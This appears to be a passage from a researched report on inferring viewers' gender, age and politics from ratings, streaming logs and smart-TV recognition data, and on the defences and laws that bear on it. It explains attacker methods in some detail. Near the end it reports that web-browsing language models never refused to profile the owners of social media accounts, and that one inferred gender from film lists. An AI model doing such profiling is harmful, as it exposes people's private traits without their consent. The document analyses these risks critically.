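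*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) found the same kind of leak in medical images. The researchers took vectors computed from patients' X-rays and used LEACE to remove information about whether each patient had a chest tube. Among patients with the same diagnosis, a classifier could still detect the tube from the edited vectors.

In *How to Profile Privacy-Conscious Users in Recommender Systems*, Benhamouda and Joye (2018) object to the midpoint protocol partly because it may not protect undeclared attributes. A user who hides her gender may still reveal her politics or sexual orientation, and it is hard to decide in advance which attributes matter. The service also needs labelled users for every attribute it helps to hide. Few people would tell a film service that they use drugs, for example, so it could not reliably estimate the bias for drug use.

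They also object that the service has to disclose some of its data to everyone, and that the protocol makes the predictions less accurate. They attribute the loss of accuracy to letting the service learn the user's vector, which therefore must not contain the private attribute.

### Calculating the vector under encryption

Benhamouda and Joye's alternative lets the user learn her own vector while revealing to the service only how many titles she has rated. She can hide that number too by adding blank entries. Because the service sees neither her ratings nor her vector, she does not need to decide which attributes are private.

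The method combines two cryptographic tools. Homomorphic encryption lets the service compute on encrypted ratings without being able to read them. Oblivious transfer lets the user retrieve one entry from a list without the service learning which one, and without the user seeing the others.

The user encrypts her ratings and requests one entry for each film she has rated. The service prepares an entry for every film in the catalogue, since it does not know which ones she wants. Each entry contains that film's contributions to the two sums in the least-squares formula. The service disguises these contributions by multiplying them by a secret number and adding random masks that cancel out over the whole request.

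In the earlier example, the user gave four stars to a film with the number 2 and two stars to a film with the number 1. Suppose the secret multiplier is 7. Here is what she has after decryption:

| | Ratings × numbers | Numbers squared |
|---|---|---|
| First film | 7 × 8 + 50 = 106 | 7 × 4 + 100 = 128 |
| Second film | 7 × 2 − 50 = −36 | 7 × 1 − 100 = −93 |
| Total | 70 | 35 |

The masks disappear from the totals, and the multiplier does too when she divides 70 by 35. She gets 2, as before, without learning either film's number. With longer vectors, the multiplier is a random matrix. The real protocol also uses remainders after division by a very large number, so that the masked values look completely random.

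To get recommendations, the user needs a further exchange, in which her program multiplies her secret vector by the service's secret title vectors. The service still has to learn the title vectors from other people's ratings.

Benhamouda and Joye timed the protocol on a laptop with a catalogue of 100 titles, vectors of eight numbers and ten ratings. The user's calculations took less than two seconds and the service's less than 150, and the two sides exchanged less than two megabytes. The service's work is proportional to

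titles × (d² + d) × ratings,

where d is the length of a vector. That is 72,000 slow encryption operations in the test. For the 3,706 films on MovieLens, vectors of 20 numbers and a user with 100 ratings, it would be about 156 million. At the same speed, one user would take about 90 hours, and the longer vectors would require larger encryption keys, which would slow each operation further. The work is easy to divide among many processors, and the code was not optimized, but the midpoint protocol needs only one subtraction per rating.

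The encrypted protocol also relies on both sides following the rules. Its security proof covers a service that tries to learn from the messages it receives, but not one that deliberately sends false entries.

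## How far the findings apply to streaming and smart-TV records

The defences that edit a rating history rely on people entering their own ratings, which a program can change before the service receives them. Streaming services log every title a subscriber plays, and smart TVs can identify almost anything on their screens, without anyone entering a rating. These logs differ from the MovieLens and Politics-and-TV data in ways that should make some inferences easier and others harder.

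### Viewing logs instead of stars

*A Large-Scale Characterization of User Behaviour in Cable TV* (2016) describes a viewing log from the set-top boxes of a large European cable operator. The log covers nine weeks in late 2015 and includes live television, programmes watched up to seven days after broadcast, and video on demand. A programme counts as viewed if someone watched it for more than ten minutes in a row. An attacker could turn this log into a user-item matrix with one row per box, using ones for viewed programmes or minutes watched instead of star ratings.

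An attacker should lose little accuracy without star ratings. Strucks's gender classifier did just as well without them, and Bertrand and Kamenica predicted ideology from viewing alone. Viewing logs also include programmes that people would never rate. However, they include programmes nobody watched, because the ten-minute rule excludes channel surfing but not a set left on in an empty room. Measuring the overall effect of using logs instead of ratings would require both from the same people, and MovieLens, Flixster and Politics-and-TV have only ratings.

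Smart TVs can collect a wider record than any single service. Their automatic content recognition (ACR) software matches a compact "fingerprint" of the picture or sound against a library of known programmes. Rijo (2026), in *ACR*, puts the rate at up to 7,200 screen captures an hour and describes the purpose as targeting advertisements. The software works whether the picture comes from cable, a streaming service or a game, according to the National Law Review's *Texas Obtains Smart TV Privacy Settlement With LG* (2026). This wider coverage should help an attacker infer party affiliation. *The Daily Show* and *The O'Reilly Factor* were on different channels, and records from a streaming service that carried neither would have provided only weaker clues.

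ACR also undermines the defences. A man using a BlurMe-style defence would have to play *Gone with the Wind* for nearly four hours to add it to his history, and no program can subtract an attribute bias from a log that the television compiles itself. His main option is to turn ACR off. *Automatic content recognition on smart TVs and manufacturers' answers to 17 questions* (2026) recounts that The Verge questioned 11 makers of televisions and streaming devices, and seven answered. Samsung, LG and Amazon said that ACR is off by default, and Roku said the same of its equivalent in the US. But when researchers at Northeastern University opted out, Samsung, Roku and Vizio sets still sent traffic consistent with ACR. The traffic was encrypted, so its contents are unconfirmed.

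### Several people, one log

A MovieLens account usually belongs to one person, but a whole household often shares a television, which makes gender harder to infer from the television's records. Suppose a classifier gives a woman's viewing a total score of +2, an 88% probability of "female", and her husband's a score of −2, or 12%. If they share an account and watch different things, the scores add up to 0 and the probability is 50%.

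Sharing can make party affiliation easier to infer, because many couples vote the same way. If each partner's viewing gives a total of +1 for "Republican" (a 73% probability), their joint history gives +2 (88%). If they watch everything together, however, the second person adds no evidence. A shared log also reveals facts about the household. In *You Are What You Watch and When You Watch* (2014), Luo, Xu and colleagues trained a classifier to infer household structure from the programmes and viewing times in internet television logs.

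To learn about one person, an attacker first has to work out who was watching. Streaming services make this easier by offering each household member a profile, though people do not always use their own. For logs without profiles, *Estimating the number of household TV profiles based in customer behaviour* (2025) estimates how many kinds of viewer produced a household's record. It fits several bell-shaped clusters to the viewing data and averages over multiple models.

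In *Who's Watching TV?*, Clark, Paiement and Provost (2023), one of whom worked at AT&T, estimate how likely each member of a household is to have watched each stretch of television. Their method learns viewing patterns from people who live alone, who serve as the labelled users because there is no doubt about who was watching in their homes. The estimates could be wrong where people who live alone have different viewing habits from people in families.

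Arini's patent, *System and method for associating individual household members with television programs viewed*, takes a similar approach to a household whose members' ages and genders are already known. It divides the log into sessions and looks up the "demographic skew" of the programmes in each one. For example, if a session has three programmes whose audiences are each 70% female, and either the wife or the husband was watching alone, the odds are (7 ÷ 3)³, or about 13 to 1, that it was the wife. The calculation treats the three programmes as independent evidence, like naive Bayes, and fails if the couple watched together. The patent uses known attributes to work out who watched what, which is the reverse of the usual attack. An attacker could then use each person's share of the log to infer something else, such as party affiliation.

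Advertisers may not need to separate the viewers in a household. A common shortcut is to count all the viewing in any household with at least one member of the target group. LG Ads' *Understanding household TV viewing behavior* also treats the household as the unit. The company followed randomly selected households from October 2018 to March 2019 and found that the number of different networks each one watched was highly consistent from month to month. Such stable habits mean that old logs could still be useful for classifying a household later, although the company overstates what a count of networks shows when it says such data reveal a household's "personality".

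### Catalogue size

Streaming services have far more titles than the 3,706 films in MovieLens 1M, so each title tends to reach a smaller share of users. If one subscriber in a thousand has watched a title, a sample of 6,000 labelled users will include about six of its viewers, and the share of women among those six could easily be off by 20 percentage points. A sample of a million labelled users will include about 1,000 viewers, and the typical error is less than two points.

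A large catalogue therefore makes inference harder for an outsider with a few thousand labelled users, but hardly for the service itself. The outsider can partly compensate by grouping titles. Roy and colleagues found that genre counts helped more on the sparse Yahoo data than on MovieLens. The only long-term evidence, from Bertrand and Kamenica, ends in 2009 and shows no gain for the attacker as the number of shows grew. But a large catalogue clearly helps an attacker re-identify people, because unusual combinations of titles single them out, as they did in the Netflix Prize records and in Beková and Alves's 2026 test on a newer MovieLens release.

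### Timestamps

Logs record when people watch, which could reveal their age or whether they work during the day. The published evidence is mixed. *Prediction and Optimal Scheduling of Advertisements in Linear Television* (2016) breaks television audiences down into rhythms that repeat once or several times a day or week. The same rhythms appeared in different demographic groups, but the pattern for men aged 65 and over suggested that older people have different viewing habits.

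In *Insights from Analysis of Video Streaming Data to Improve Resource Management* (2018), by contrast, daily viewing curves looked alike for all age groups and both sexes, rising quickly after 7 p.m. Women outnumbered men throughout the day, but only because the service had more female users. The hour at which someone streams a video may therefore be of little use for inferring their gender.

Neither study tried to classify individuals. Even if men and women watch at the same hours, title and time together could still be informative, for instance if a cartoon plays every weekday at 4 p.m. Luo and colleagues used viewing times in a classifier, but to infer the structure of a household rather than one person's age or gender.

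### Language models that need no labelled users

Nearly all the attacks on rating histories require labelled users. Language models are trained on a great deal of text about films and their audiences, so an attacker can use one to guess a viewer's traits from a list of titles, without any labelled users.

*Improving Recommendation Fairness without Sensitive Attributes Using Multi-Persona LLMs* tested whether Llama-3-8B, a small open-weight model, could infer the gender of MovieLens 1M users from the films they had watched. It also had the model answer as several invented people with different backgrounds and took a majority vote. For comparison, the paper divided the users into two groups with standard clustering methods, which also need no labels.

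| Method | Accuracy | F-score |
|---|---|---|
| Random labels | 50.6% | 0.595 |
| Best clustering method | 58.5% | 0.710 |
| Language model, one answer | 71.9% | 0.799 |
| Language model, majority vote | 76.4% | 0.835 |
| Always "male" | 71.7% | 0.835 |

The last row, always guessing "male", is not in the paper, which compares the model only with random labels and clustering. A single answer from the model is no more accurate than this baseline, and the majority vote is five percentage points more accurate. But the F-scores show that the model does distinguish men from women. If those scores describe men, which would fit the other figures, the majority vote correctly labelled about 83% of the men and 59% of the women. That is a balanced accuracy of about 71%, the same as logistic regression achieved in the 2019 reproduction after training on thousands of labelled users. The better-tuned classifier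 of Roy and colleagues reached about 78%.

According to its explanations, the model classified one user as female because of *Cinderella*, *Titanic* and *My Fair Lady* and a lack of action films, and another as male because of *Blade*, *Men in Black* and the Indiana Jones films. These are much the same stereotypes that Roy and colleagues tested, so the model is likely to misclassify people whose tastes are unusual for their gender. The result may also be too favourable, because MovieLens 1M, which includes the users' genders, has been public since 2003 and may have been in the language model's training data.

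To protect users, the researchers trained a recommender to keep these inferred genders out of its user vectors, then tested the vectors with a probe trained on users' true genders. For a matrix factorization recommender, the probe's AUC fell from 0.716 to 0.597, while the recommender's NDCG barely changed, from 0.231 to 0.230. A service can thus reduce this leak by inferring users' genders instead of asking for them.

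No comparable test from 2025 or 2026 appears to cover age, party affiliation or television histories. The closest evidence comes from *When Ads Become Profiles* (Chen, Tag and colleagues, 2026), which used 435,314 Facebook ads that a browser plugin had collected from 891 Australian volunteers. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash described each ad, then processed the descriptions one browsing session at a time and listed clues about the user. From all of a user's notes, it then predicted six attributes. It was given no labelled examples.

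Chen and colleagues compare the guesses with what an attacker would expect from the Australian census and election studies, but their volunteers were very different from the population. For party, the guess based on national figures was the Liberal–National Coalition, which only 3% of the volunteers supported. The table therefore uses the largest group among the volunteers as its baseline, leaving out the people whom Chen and colleagues excluded for each attribute. The ranges cover two versions of the instructions, one of which included information about Australian culture.

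| Attribute | Always guessing the largest group | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Gender (2 groups) | 63.5% | 74.9–76.4% |
| Age (7 groups) | 20.8% | 40.8–41.2% |
| Party preference (5 groups) | 37.1% | 39.9–41.6% |
| Education (3 groups) | 42.0% | 44.4–44.9% |
| Employment (3 groups) | 56.7% | 62.0–62.5% |
| Income (12 groups) | 16.5% | 9.0–9.1% |

The model beat always guessing the largest group by 11 to 13 points for gender and about 20 for age, but by only three to five for party preference. This baseline slightly understates the model's gain on party preference, because an attacker who knew nothing about the users' politics would not know that Labor was the largest group here. Even so, the results are much weaker evidence of political inference than the comparison with the census suggests.

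Ads also differ from viewing records because advertisers can choose their audiences by age and gender, which most users have told Facebook. The model may partly have recovered this stated information, whereas a viewing log reflects only what people chose to watch. When the researchers shuffled the order of the ads, accuracy fell from 74.9% to 70.4% for gender and from 41.2% to 38.0% for age, but stayed the same for party. Order may therefore matter in viewing logs too, although the researchers' test concerned the order of ads and not the time of day.

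On 100 single sessions, Gemini 2.0 Flash identified gender correctly 60% of the time, six human judges averaged 74%, and OpenAI's newer GPT-5 reached 76%. With so few sessions, the difference between GPT-5 and the human judges is not meaningful, but the gap between the two models is probably real. The film test used a much smaller model than either, so a current model would probably beat the 76% accuracy reported in that test. Cost is hardly an obstacle, since Chen and colleagues estimate that their method was 223 times cheaper than human judges and 52 times faster.

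More recent results, in *LLM Recommenders Produce Demographic Inequality Through Content Preferences* (2026), are less encouraging for the attacker. The paper reports how well several companies' models inferred the demographics of 1,000 people from their posts. It uses the appropriate baseline, which is always guessing the most common group. The models beat that baseline modestly for gender but not for most other attributes. Anthropic's Claude was right about race 79% of the time, the same as always answering "White".

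An attacker may not have to supply the data. Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2025), in *Web-Browsing LLMs Can Access Social Media Profiles and Infer User Demographics*, gave models with web access only a username on the social network X. In tests on accounts the researchers had set up, GPT-4o and two other models never refused to look up the profile and guess the owner's age, gender and politics. The same approach might work on public profiles at film-rating sites, but the experiment did not include any.

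### Commercial use and consent

In the best-documented commercial case, demographic data was bought rather than inferred. In 2017 the US Federal Trade Commission and the state of New Jersey accused the television maker Vizio of recording second by second what people watched on 11 million sets, without their informed consent. Vizio sold the viewing histories to other companies. With Vizio's help, data brokers matched the televisions' internet addresses to households and added details such as sex, age, income, marital status and education. Vizio paid $2.2 million to settle and agreed to obtain express consent and delete much of the older data.

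The FTC's case against Vizio concerned the collection and disclosure of viewing data, and the agency did not accuse the company of predicting anyone's attributes from it. But an attacker could train a classifier on viewing histories combined with purchased demographics, then use it to infer the demographics of households that the brokers could not match. Viewing data of this kind remain on the market. Rijo (2026), in *One LG TV mapped 38 devices on the network*, describes a television that produced four gigabytes of fingerprints a month for a dataset that advertising buyers already use.

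Texas brought the most prominent recent cases in December 2025, when it sued Sony, Samsung, LG, Hisense and TCL over automatic content recognition (ACR), according to the Texas Attorney General's *Ken Paxton Warns Texans About CCP-Aligned Smart TVs* (2025). On January 5, 2026, a court temporarily barred Samsung from collecting ACR data from Texans, but it withdrew the order a day later, according to CyberInsider's *Samsung to update smart TV data practices following Texas lawsuit*. Samsung settled in February, agreeing to collect ACR data only with informed consent and to show a clear and conspicuous consent screen, according to Bloomberg Government's *Samsung Updates Privacy Notice to End Paxton TV Spying Lawsuit* (2026). LG accepted similar terms in May, including a pop-up that explains how it may collect and use viewing data, according to FOX 26 Houston's *LG to alert smart TV users of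 data collection*.

In a separate case, Florida accused Roku of illegally collecting and selling children's data. To resolve the suit, Roku agreed to spend an estimated $25 million on parental controls and privacy protections, according to Law360's *Fla., Roku Resolve Children's Data Privacy Suit*.

The Texas settlements let viewers decide whether the manufacturer collects their viewing data. As reported, they do not restrict what a company may infer about viewers who agree. Someone who clicks "accept" to get past a pop-up may not realize that their viewing data could indicate how they vote.

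### The Video Privacy Protection Act

Congress passed the Video Privacy Protection Act, the main US law on viewing records, in 1988, after a newspaper published a list of videos that the family of Robert Bork, a Supreme Court nominee, had rented. The Act prohibits video providers from knowingly disclosing information that identifies a person as having requested or obtained specific videos, with exceptions such as consent.

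The Act concerns disclosure, and a streaming service discloses nothing when it uses its own logs to estimate how a subscriber votes. If the service then sold a list of probable Republicans without naming any programmes, the Act might still not apply, because the list would not reveal what anyone had watched.

Courts disagree about whom the Act protects. In *Salazar v. Paramount Global*, a man had signed up for a sports website's newsletter and watched the site's videos, which contained a Facebook tracking tool, according to Balls and Strikes' *The Supreme Court’s Right Flank Wants to Give You Fewer Privacy Rights* (2026). Paramount argues that only people who subscribe to video services can sue. Two federal appeals courts, the Sixth and D.C. Circuits, agree, according to MediaPost's *Alliance Calls For Narrow Definition Of Consumer In Paramount Video Case* (2026), while the Second and Seventh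 Circuits read the Act more broadly.

The Supreme Court heard the case on October 14, 2026. Ford (2026), in *The Supreme Court Is Leaning Toward a Digital Privacy Victory*, expected a win for privacy, whereas Law360's *Justices Appear Wary Of Broad Reach For Video Privacy Law* emphasized several justices' concern about a flood of lawsuits. The ruling will matter for websites that show videos alongside other content, but streaming subscribers qualify under either reading of the Act, and neither reading would extend it to inference.

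The plaintiffs in a class action filed against Amazon in 2026 are trying to apply the Act to ACR. In *Amazon Fire TV Privacy Class Action Lawsuit (2026)*, Levine (2026) summarizes their claim that Fire TV devices record what is on the screen and that Amazon sells the data to advertisers without consent. These allegations concern disclosure and have not been proven.

The suit over the Netflix Prize came closer to addressing inference. Four subscribers sued Netflix in December 2009, partly under the Act. One was a mother who had kept her sexual orientation private and feared that her film ratings would reveal it. For that to happen, someone would have had to find her record and then infer her orientation from the titles. The claim under the Act concerned only the release of the records. Netflix settled in March 2010, so no court decided whether the release was illegal. It also cancelled a second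 contest, for which it had planned to publish subscribers' film choices labelled with their ages, genders and zip codes.

### Laws that cover inferred facts

European law addresses inference more directly. The General Data Protection Regulation restricts the use of data that reveal political opinions, religious beliefs, sexual orientation and certain other sensitive facts. In August 2022 the EU Court of Justice ruled that the restriction also covers data that reveal such facts only indirectly. The case concerned a Lithuanian anti-corruption law that required officials to declare their partners' names for publication online. The court reasoned that a partner's name can reveal an official's sexual orientation even though the declaration does not mention it.

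By the same reasoning, a viewing log could count as sensitive if it reveals someone's politics. Gender and age are not on the regulation's list of sensitive facts, so inferring them from a log falls under the ordinary rules for personal data. It is less clear how reliable an inference must be for the log to count as sensitive. The name of a man's husband is strong evidence of his sexual orientation, but the best television classifiers identified ideology or party correctly only around 71% of the time.

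California's privacy law also defines personal information to include inferences that a business draws to build a profile of a consumer. In 2022 the state's attorney general concluded that consumers have a right to see these inferences. Californians can therefore ask a streaming service whether it has inferred their political views, but the law does not generally prohibit the service from doing so.
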